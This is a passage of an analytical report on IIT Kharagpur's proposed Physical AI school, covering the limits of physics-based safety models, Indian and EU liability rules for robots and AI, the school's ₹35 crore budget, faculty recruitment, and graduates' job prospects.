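Even a perfect balance can rest on wrong numbers. Consider how much room a car needs behind another car that may brake suddenly. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, published a rule for this in 2017. If both cars travel at speed v, a simplified version is

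gap = vt + v²/(2b) − v²/(2f),

where t is the reaction time, b is how hard the following car can brake and f is how hard the car in front can brake. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, b = 4 m/s² and f = 8 m/s², the gap should be 35 m. If worn tyres reduce b to 3 m/s², it should be 52 m. Software that still assumes good tyres would follow the equation exactly and drive 17 m too close.

Physical reasoning can fail completely when a sensor is faulty. The Boeing 737 MAX had software that pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle, because a wing can then lose lift. The software used no machine learning, and an engineer could explain every step, but it relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, the sensor in use wrongly reported a steep angle, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and 346 people died. Comparing the aircraft's two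 sensors would have revealed that they disagreed.

Physics limits how fast a pedestrian can move, but a fit adult can still cover several metres in a second, so a car that allowed for every physically possible movement could never pass a busy pavement. Driving there requires assuming that most people won't jump into the road, which is an assumption about human behaviour that no physical law supports.

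A model with accurate physics can also give harmful advice if it is given the wrong goal. Suppose the operator of a dam asks its digital twin how to produce as much electricity as possible. The twin may recommend keeping the reservoir nearly full before the monsoon. Its equations for water and turbines could all be correct, and the villages downstream would still flood if a storm brought more water than the reservoir could hold. Someone has to include the safety of those villages in the goal, along with electricity production.

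Nobody seems to have shown from accident records that physics-informed systems hurt fewer people than other AI. The case for these systems is strongest where engineers know the equations well and use those equations as an independent check on the model and its sensors. It is weakest for driving and for looking after people, where much of the danger comes from what humans do.

### Who answers for harm in India

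India had no AI-specific law in early December 2026. In November 2025, the IT ministry published national guidelines built on seven principles, but companies do not have to follow them. According to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines*, the ministry's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, stressed at the time that the government had deliberately avoided prescriptive rules for now. He said the government would consult widely and strengthen existing laws.

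Two of the principles in *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary from the Press Information Bureau, are close to the School's promise. Accountability should depend on what each party does, how much harm is possible and how careful the party has to be. "Understandable by Design" calls for clear explanations of how a system works, but only "to the extent technically feasible", so a company with an opaque robot model could reasonably argue that it already complies.

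The committee that drafted the guidelines found that voluntary frameworks have no legal force and that it is unclear how liability should be divided among developers, users and the organisations deploying AI. According to the Press Information Bureau, the committee recommended duties in proportion to each party's role and risk, a national system for reporting AI incidents, and compulsory human oversight in sensitive and critical sectors. Nobody can approve 50 robot commands a second, so human oversight of a robot would have to mean setting limits in advance and keeping a stop button within reach.

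In December 2025 the government told the upper house of parliament that India did not need a single law covering AI at that stage. On 23 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India now needed one because of AI's risks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). He mentioned manufacturing among the sectors adopting AI quickly but proposed no specific duties for it.

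Vaishnaw promised on 8 October to publish a consultation paper within a month. It was still delayed on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay came amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption, so the eventual law may focus more on cyberattacks than on robots.

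In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that India should adopt the European Union's approach, in which legal duties increase with risk, and hold the state to the same standard as business. Covering the state matters for Physical AI because governments run many of the hospitals, roads and power grids that would use it.

Until then, an injured person has to rely on general law, and the result depends heavily on who they are. A factory worker hurt by a robot can usually claim compensation from the employer or a state insurance scheme without proving that anyone was careless. A paying hospital patient can bring a consumer complaint, but under a 1995 Supreme Court decision, a patient at a hospital that treats everyone free generally cannot and would have to sue for negligence. A visitor knocked over by a hospital robot would probably have to sue for negligence too.

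Suing for negligence means showing who was careless, which is difficult when one company made the robot, another trained its model and a third installed it. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 makes manufacturers liable for defective products, but it defines a product mainly as a physical thing. A robot clearly qualifies, but it is less certain that a model the hospital downloaded separately does.

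On 30 October 2026 the Data Security Council of India, an industry body, published a guide to liability for AI agents that act on their own. It covers how to divide liability among AI's developers, service providers and the businesses that use it, according to Business Standard's *Data Security Council unveils AI liability guide for Indian enterprises* (2026). Rediff's *DSCI Releases India-Focused AI Liability Guide For Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a discussion paper, open to comment, on how existing legal doctrines apply. Companies could use it to write clearer contracts, but a contract between two companies doesn't bind the visitor in the corridor.

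### Medical software and driverless vehicles

Rules are firmer in medicine, where Indian law has treated software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device since 2020, so its maker needs a licence. The Medical Devices Rules of 2017 sort devices by risk into classes A to D, with D the highest. In June 2026 the health ministry proposed cutting the time limit for licensing from 105 days to 90 for classes C and D, which include heart stents and hip implants, and from 140 days to 115 for class B, according to IANS's *Govt proposes faster approval timelines for medical device manufacturing licences* (2026).

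A licence of this kind suits a product that stays the same. The digital twin for diabetes changed its patients' pump settings every two weeks, and a model that kept learning could come to differ from the version officials had examined. Regulators can approve a range of changes in advance, but the maker has to show that the whole range is safe. Kharagpur's surgical project doesn't face this problem yet, because it uses only artificial tissue and models.

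Indian law mostly does not address driverless vehicles. The Motor Vehicles Act of 1988 was written for vehicles with a licensed human driver and has no category for a car without one, so a company has no ordinary way to put driverless taxis on Indian roads. Since 2019 the Act has let the central government exempt types of vehicle from its rules for research, which could cover trials.

The law is clearer about compensation for crashes than about whether self-driving vehicles are allowed. A motor vehicle's owner or insurer must pay ₹500,000 for a death and ₹250,000 for a serious injury, without any proof of fault. This should apply whether a person or a computer was steering. Claims for larger sums usually depend on proving fault, so a victim's family might have to find out why a neural network failed to brake.

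Officials are nevertheless preparing for more automation. In June 2026 the government published draft rules on cybersecurity and software updates in vehicles. According to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran, the rules would apply first to cars at Level 3 and above, which can drive themselves in some conditions, starting in October 2026 for new models and April 2027 for existing ones. Also in June 2026, India stopped requiring licences for the radio frequencies that car radar and connected-car systems use, according to Autocar India's *India clears path for self-driving and vehicle safety technology*.

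Automatic emergency braking, a kind of safety filter that corrects the human driver, is a more immediate measure. The road ministry has proposed requiring it in new car models from October 2030 and in older models still in production from October 2032, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt proposes mandatory automatic emergency braking in new car models* (2026). Engineers at the School could test whether such systems recognise auto-rickshaws, cattle and two people on a scooter, without waiting for a law on driverless cars.

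### The European contrast

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and due to apply from 20 January 2027, has specific rules for machines that learn. If a machine uses machine learning to perform a safety function, such as stopping a saw when a hand comes near, and its behaviour can change as it learns, the maker cannot certify it until an independent body has assessed it.

The regulation also bars a learning machine from going beyond the task and space its maker has defined, a limit that a safety filter could help to enforce. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. Its safety software has to record data about its decisions, which must be kept for a year. The machine must also log new versions of the safety software, and those records must be kept for five years. An investigator could then establish which version was running when a robot hit someone and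 what the sensor readings were. The regulation does not require the model itself to be readable.

A European Union directive also settles that software is a product. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026, and under it a maker can be liable for a defect without having been careless. If the technology is so complex that an injured person would struggle to prove the defect, a court can presume one, and the maker must then disprove it. The visitor in the hospital corridor would therefore have a considerably easier case in Germany than in India.

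## What ₹35 crore can pay for, and who would be taught

The School would have ₹35 crore (about $3.8 million) for all its work, including the skilled people, spare machines and time needed to test robots for safety. The institute has not published a spending plan, but it is possible to estimate what different plans would allow.

### Spending the money or investing it

₹35 crore would give the School ₹3.5 crore a year if the institute spent it evenly over ten years, or ₹1.4 crore a year indefinitely if the institute invested it all and paid out 4% a year. At that payout rate, the fund would keep its buying power if, for example, the investments earned 8% and prices rose by 4%.

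The difference is larger than it looks, because money waiting to be spent also earns a return. If that return were 4% above inflation, the School could spend

35 × 0.04 / (1 − 1.04⁻¹⁰) ≈ ₹4.3 crore

a year for ten years, in today's rupees. This assumes that all the money arrives at the start, and the donors may well pay in instalments. By the end, the School would have nothing left. An endowment would have paid out only ₹14 crore by then but would still be worth ₹35 crore.

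The institute could also combine the two. It could spend ₹15 crore on laboratories at the start and invest the remaining ₹20 crore, which would bring in ₹0.8 crore a year towards running the laboratories.

Vinod Gupta's earlier donations to the institute helped to start two schools. In March 2019, he brought a cheque for $1 million to endow a professorship named after A. S. Davis, who had taught him thermodynamics. The fund tops up a senior professor's salary, according to Chowdhury (2019) in *Call to expand AI research by IIT*, a report for the Kolkata newspaper The Telegraph.

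### What people and equipment cost

A new professor at IIT-Kharagpur starts on a basic salary of ₹159,100 a month, according to FacultyPlus' *Special Recruitment Drive 2026 for Various Faculty Positions at IIT Kharagpur*. An assistant professor on the regular scale starts on ₹101,500. Other IITs pay the same, including IIT Jammu for professors (*Special Recruitment Drive for SC/ST/OBC/EWS/PwD for Faculty Positions*, 2026) and IIT Kanpur for assistant professors.

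On top of this comes the dearness allowance, a supplement that offsets inflation. It rose to 63% of basic pay from July 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Centre Announces 3% DA Hike For Central Govt Employees, Pensioners* (2026). A new professor therefore earns

₹159,100 × 1.63 × 12 ≈ ₹3.1 million a year,

or ₹0.31 crore. An employer's pension contribution of 14%, the central government's usual rate, brings the cost to about ₹0.35 crore before housing.

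| Item | Cost (₹ crore) | Share of ₹3.5 crore | Share of ₹1.4 crore |
|---|---|---|---|
| New professor, one year | 0.35 | 10% | 25% |
| New assistant professor, one year | 0.23 | 6% | 16% |
| Ten doctoral students, one year | 0.48 | 14% | 34% |
| Two-armed robot on wheels | 0.29 | 8% | 21% |
| Server with eight AI chips | 2.8 | 79% | 197% |
| Eight rented AI chips, one year | 0.46 | 13% | 33% |

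The doctoral figure uses the standard government stipend, which averages ₹40,000 a month over five years. The robot is Mobile ALOHA, which Stanford University researchers built for about $32,000 in 2024. The server price is roughly $300,000, which buyers were paying in 2024 for a machine with eight NVIDIA H100 chips. Indian taxes and shipping would add to the robot and server prices. The rental price is ₹65 per chip per hour, the average the Indian government has quoted for its subsidised national pool, which includes several types of chip.

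On ₹3.5 crore a year, the School could employ a professor and four assistant professors, support ten doctoral students, rent eight chips around the clock and buy a two-armed robot every year. About ₹1 crore would remain for technicians, sensors and repairs. On ₹1.4 crore a year, the five academics' salaries alone would take 90% of the money.

However, the School may not need to pay its academics from the ₹35 crore. IITs normally pay permanent staff out of their government grants, and Kharagpur has hundreds of vacant posts. If the institute filled a few of these posts with people for the School, the gifts could go to equipment and students, and even the smaller income would be useful.

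Buying a server looks like poor value. For the price of one, the School could rent eight chips for about six years, by which time much better ones would be on sale. But it would have to apply for a share of the national pool. A laboratory that controls a robot also needs some computing on site, because a slow connection can delay the robot's next movement.

Some equipment is too expensive for the School. A new da Vinci surgical robot can cost around $2 million, more than half of the School's budget, which helps explain why Kharagpur's surgical project uses parts from retired ones. Carnegie Mellon announced its automated laboratory in 2021 as a $40 million project.

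### How the gift compares with others

In September 2026, IIT Madras and Bechtel India, part of an American construction company, launched a ₹3.3 crore robotics laboratory for the building industry, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras with Bechtel India launches ₹3.30 crore construction robotics lab* (2026). The School's whole budget would pay for about ten laboratories of that size and leave almost nothing to run them.

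Kharagpur's Vikram Sodhi centre, which develops AI for geology and mining, is a better comparison because its budget covers a set period. Sodhi, a mining investor, promised ₹15 crore over five years, according to ThePrint's *IIT-Kharagpur launches centre for AI-enabled geological and mining systems* (2026). That is ₹3 crore a year for one industry. The School would have ₹3.5 crore a year under the ten-year plan, but split evenly across its seven areas, that would be only ₹0.5 crore a year for each.

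The Sodhi centre also has a cheap source of real data, because mining companies are to supply it for a series of research challenges. One of the centre's subjects is predicting when machines will need maintenance. The School could use the same data to teach students about digital twins, if the companies agreed.

Google's grant of November 2026 is larger than any of these. It will pay for research, training, and tools and technical resources that people across the campus can use, according to The Pioneer's *Google commits $5 million to IIT Kharagpur for AI research* (2026). It is also large compared with Google's other Indian grants. Outlook Business' *Google Steps up India Commitment With $13 Mn for AI Innovation* reports $8 million shared among four AI centres and $2 million for a language-technology hub at IIT Bombay.

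Google's stated research subjects do not include robotics, so the grant is unlikely to equip a robot laboratory. But the School might benefit from the shared tools and from the materials research, where robots can run many of the experiments.

### Gupta's advice in 2019

When Gupta came to Kolkata with his cheque in 2019, he said the institute needed a world-class AI research centre and might raise $25–50 million for it. Chowdhury reports that later in the same interview Gupta suggested $50 million or even $100 million, and said some universities abroad were investing $100 million to $500 million in AI.

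The School's $3.8 million is 8–15% of Gupta's $25–50 million range for a research centre that could compete with the best in the world. He did not say how he arrived at that range, and the School is at least partly for teaching, which costs less, so the gap does not make the School a failure by his standard. But the comparison suggests that he would not expect ₹35 crore to pay for world-class research in seven fields.

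Gupta also wanted the institute to approach Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive and a Kharagpur graduate, and offer to name the centre after him. The dean of alumni affairs replied that the institute would look into it.

In December 2025 the institute's director, Suman Chakraborty, and several alumni met Pichai at Google's headquarters, according to ThePrint's *IIT-Kharagpur director meets Google CEO* (2025). Google's grant followed eleven months later. Chakraborty credited Pichai with the idea of funding applied AI research, according to Rediff's *Google's $5 Million Boost For IIT Kharagpur's AI Future* (2026). Gupta's advice may have helped, but asking the head of Google for money is not an unusual idea, and the meeting came more than six years after the interview.

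Taken together, Kharagpur's AI projects do reach Gupta's range:

| Source of money | US dollars (approx.) |
|---|---|
| AI4ICPS hub | $18.5 million |
| Google | $5 million |
| Jyoti Chatterjee school | up to $5 million |
| Benjamin Gupta School | $3.8 million |
| Vikram Sodhi centre | $1.6 million |
| Total | up to $33.9 million |

The $34 million total overstates what is available, since the hub has had its funding for several years and has presumably spent much of it. The money belongs to five separate projects with different managers and purposes. If each project buys its own servers and hires its own engineers, the institute will get much less from $34 million than a single centre would. The School's prospects therefore depend a good deal on whether the projects can share equipment and staff.

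### The case for a small school

Much of the research the School wants to do is cheap. The physics-informed network that solved Burgers' equation in 2017 trained in about a minute. A student can build a digital twin of a water pump with a few sensors and an ordinary computer, then damage the pump on purpose to test whether the twin detects the fault.

Neural operators need more computing, mainly to produce the training examples. Kharagpur already has a supercomputer for this, PARAM Shakti, which opened in 2022 under a national programme. In Huang and Stuart's car test, an air-flow simulation took 31 minutes on 256 processor cores. A modest training set would need perhaps 500 simulations like it, which would take about 11 days on that many cores, a small part of the machine.

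Robotics has become cheaper too, because companies give away some of the most expensive work. In February 2025 Physical Intelligence released its first robot model, π0, for anyone to download and adapt. According to its instructions, a light form of retraining works on a single gaming graphics card, which costs a couple of thousand dollars. A student could start with π0, record an hour or two of a robot sorting vegetables to retrain it, and spend most of the term finding out when the retrained model fails.

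This kind of work suits a small school because testing needs careful people more than money. McGreivy and Hakim's review of fluid simulation, for example, mainly took patience to read the papers and repeat some of the tests. Foreign companies also have little reason to check how their robots cope with Indian kitchens, power cuts or monsoon humidity.

Sharing has limits, though. A supercomputer with a queue of users is no use for controlling a robot that must respond within a tenth of a second, and professors who join the School part-time still have duties in their own departments. The School would also have to maintain its equipment. If maintenance costs 5–10% of the purchase price each year, which is common for scientific instruments, ₹15 crore of laboratories would need ₹0.75–1.5 crore a year. The income from an endowment of the remaining ₹20 crore would barely cover the lower figure.

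The School would probably do better to start with two or three areas. Physics-informed machine learning and digital twins would be the cheapest pair, and either could share sensors with one modest robot laboratory. Starting in all seven areas would leave each with a few people and too little money to do much.

### Finding the teachers

The school may find it harder to recruit staff than to get funding. *AIOBCSA questions SC, ST, OBC faculty representation at IITs; calls for reservations* (Kumari, 2026) cites IIT-Kharagpur's reply to a freedom-of-information request, which showed that the institute had filled 776 of its 1,600 approved academic posts in February 2026, leaving more than half vacant. IIT Kanpur had filled 581 of its 957 posts, or about 61%.

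Kharagpur already had 798 faculty vacancies in August 2022, the most of any IIT, according to Careers360's *Over 4,500 faculty positions vacant in 23 IITs* (2022). The government then told the institutes to fill their posts urgently, and together they filled more than 3,500 vacancies by May 2026, according to News Arena's *IIT faculty vacancies down, student-teacher ratio unclear* (2026). Kharagpur still had more empty posts in 2026 than in 2022. Professors retire or leave, and the government approves new posts as student numbers grow, so vacancies can rise even when an institute hires steadily.

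IITs are supposed to have one academic for every ten students. If Kharagpur's 1,600 posts match that rule, it has about 16,000 students and one academic for every 21 of them. Existing staff therefore already spend much of their time teaching, which weakens the argument that they could run the School alongside their other work.

The vacancies help the School, because the institute should not need approval for extra posts. The institute also doesn't fix the number of posts at each rank, so it could hire a few senior people or a larger number of junior ones. The Ministry of Education plays no active part in choosing whom to hire, according to its *Filling up of Faculty Vacancies in Higher Education Institutions* (2026).

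Pay is the more serious obstacle. Some IIT graduates start in industry on more than the ₹0.31 crore a new professor earns, and people who understand both robots and machine learning have plenty of other offers. A new pay commission is holding consultations, according to Prokerala's *Diwali bonanza* (2026), so government pay may soon rise. That would make recruitment easier, but it would also raise the cost of any posts the School funded from a fixed endowment.

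The money would support more people if it funded salary top-ups, like the one Gupta endowed in 2019, instead of whole salaries. If each top-up were worth ₹0.1 crore a year, an income of ₹1.4 crore could fund 14. The School could also hire engineers from industry part-time. IITs already use "professors of practice" for this and have about 460 visiting academics between them. An engineer who has spent ten years maintaining turbines could teach students more about faulty sensors than most professors can, even if they have published nothing.

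### Engineers, scientists and doctors

The groups the School hopes to teach would arrive with different gaps in their knowledge. Mechanical engineers will know how a beam bends but may never have trained a neural network, and many doctors last studied calculus in secondary school.

IIT Kharagpur is the first IIT to offer a recognised MD, which in India is a specialist degree for qualified doctors. It has 12 places in six specialisations for 2026–27, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Kharagpur becomes first IIT to offer MD programmes* (2026). Twelve students with hospital duties are too few for a separate degree in Physical AI, but they could join a short course with engineers. A mixed team could test a digital twin on stored glucose readings, with the doctor identifying recommendations that could hurt a patient and the engineer finding out why the twin made them.

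A class of 60 students could learn on real machines with three robots, which would cost about ₹0.9 crore. If the students work in pairs and each pair needs a robot for three hours a week, the class needs 90 hours a week. Three robots that are each available for 40 hours a week would provide 120, leaving 30 for repairs. Students could make their first attempts in simulation, where a collision wouldn't damage a robot.

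Demand so far is clearest among working professionals. India Education Diary's *India's Senior Tech Workforce Turns to IIT Kharagpur for AI Upskilling* (2026) reports that enrolment in the institute's first online AI courses for executives tripled from one quarter to the next, and that the institute is expanding from four courses to seven. Enrolment can triple more easily when it starts from a small base.

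Short courses could also help pay for the School. If 200 professionals each paid ₹100,000 a year, they would bring in ₹2 crore annually, more than a ₹35 crore endowment would. Part of that money would go towards teaching them. Physics-informed machine learning can be taught online because it needs only a computer. Robotics is harder to teach online, so the School might have to add a week or two on campus.

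The planned AI degree for Bengali-medium students is separate from the School and would reach a different group. Naya India reports that Chakraborty said access to IIT-quality teaching should not be limited, even if places at an IIT may be. He also argued that language can leave academically gifted students feeling inferior or struggling to express themselves. If the degree includes robots or sensors, its students might need the same laboratories as the School's students.

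The School, the Bengali-medium degree, the executive courses and Google's training programme will all need people who can teach AI, and might need the same teachers as the Department of Artificial Intelligence, which has a bachelor's degree to run. Recorded lectures can reach any number of students, but someone still has to mark projects and supervise laboratories. Half the institute's posts are empty, so it may have to start some of these programmes later than it hopes.

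### Whether graduates would find work

India wants more people with AI skills, though nobody knows how many. In 2025 the consultancy Bain predicted that the country would have 2.3 million AI job openings by 2027 and about 1.2 million people to fill them. Bain sells advice on AI, and its forecast covers all kinds of AI work, most of which involves no machinery.

Indian factories installed about 9,100 industrial robots in 2024, a record for the country and 7% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 that year. Many factory robots need no AI, so the Indian market for Physical AI specialists is probably still small, even if it is growing.

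AI may be taking away some of the office jobs that engineering graduates have relied on. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University published a study of payroll records for millions of American workers. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. But Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours in Denmark up to 2024, so the American result may not hold everywhere.

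There is less evidence from India. A white paper from IIT Madras warns that AI is putting young people's jobs at risk, according to a headline linked from Deshmukh (2026), in *IITカラグプル校、インド初のフィジカルAI専門教育・研究機関を設立へ*. Careers360, which published Kumari's report, said the 2026 hiring season at the IITs brought fewer Big Tech jobs, tighter criteria and more offers from startups. A parliamentary committee found an earlier decline, with the share of engineering undergraduates who got jobs through campus recruitment falling at all of the 23 IITs except IIT BHU between 2021–22 and 2023–24. AI was probably not the main cause then, because technology companies everywhere were cutting back after a pandemic hiring boom.

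In October 2025 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, estimated that India's technology services industry could lose about two million jobs by 2031, but that the country could gain up to four million with the right training. That range is too wide to help a student choose a degree.

Physical AI could be a safer choice for students than pure software, because someone still has to install sensors, calibrate robots and work out why a machine has stopped. But robots may take over some of that work too, and a graduate who can only adapt this year's robot model could find that next year's model doesn't need adapting. The safest degree would probably give students thorough training in one branch of engineering or science, with AI as a second skill, so that a mechanical engineer from the School could still get a job in a pump factory that has no robots.
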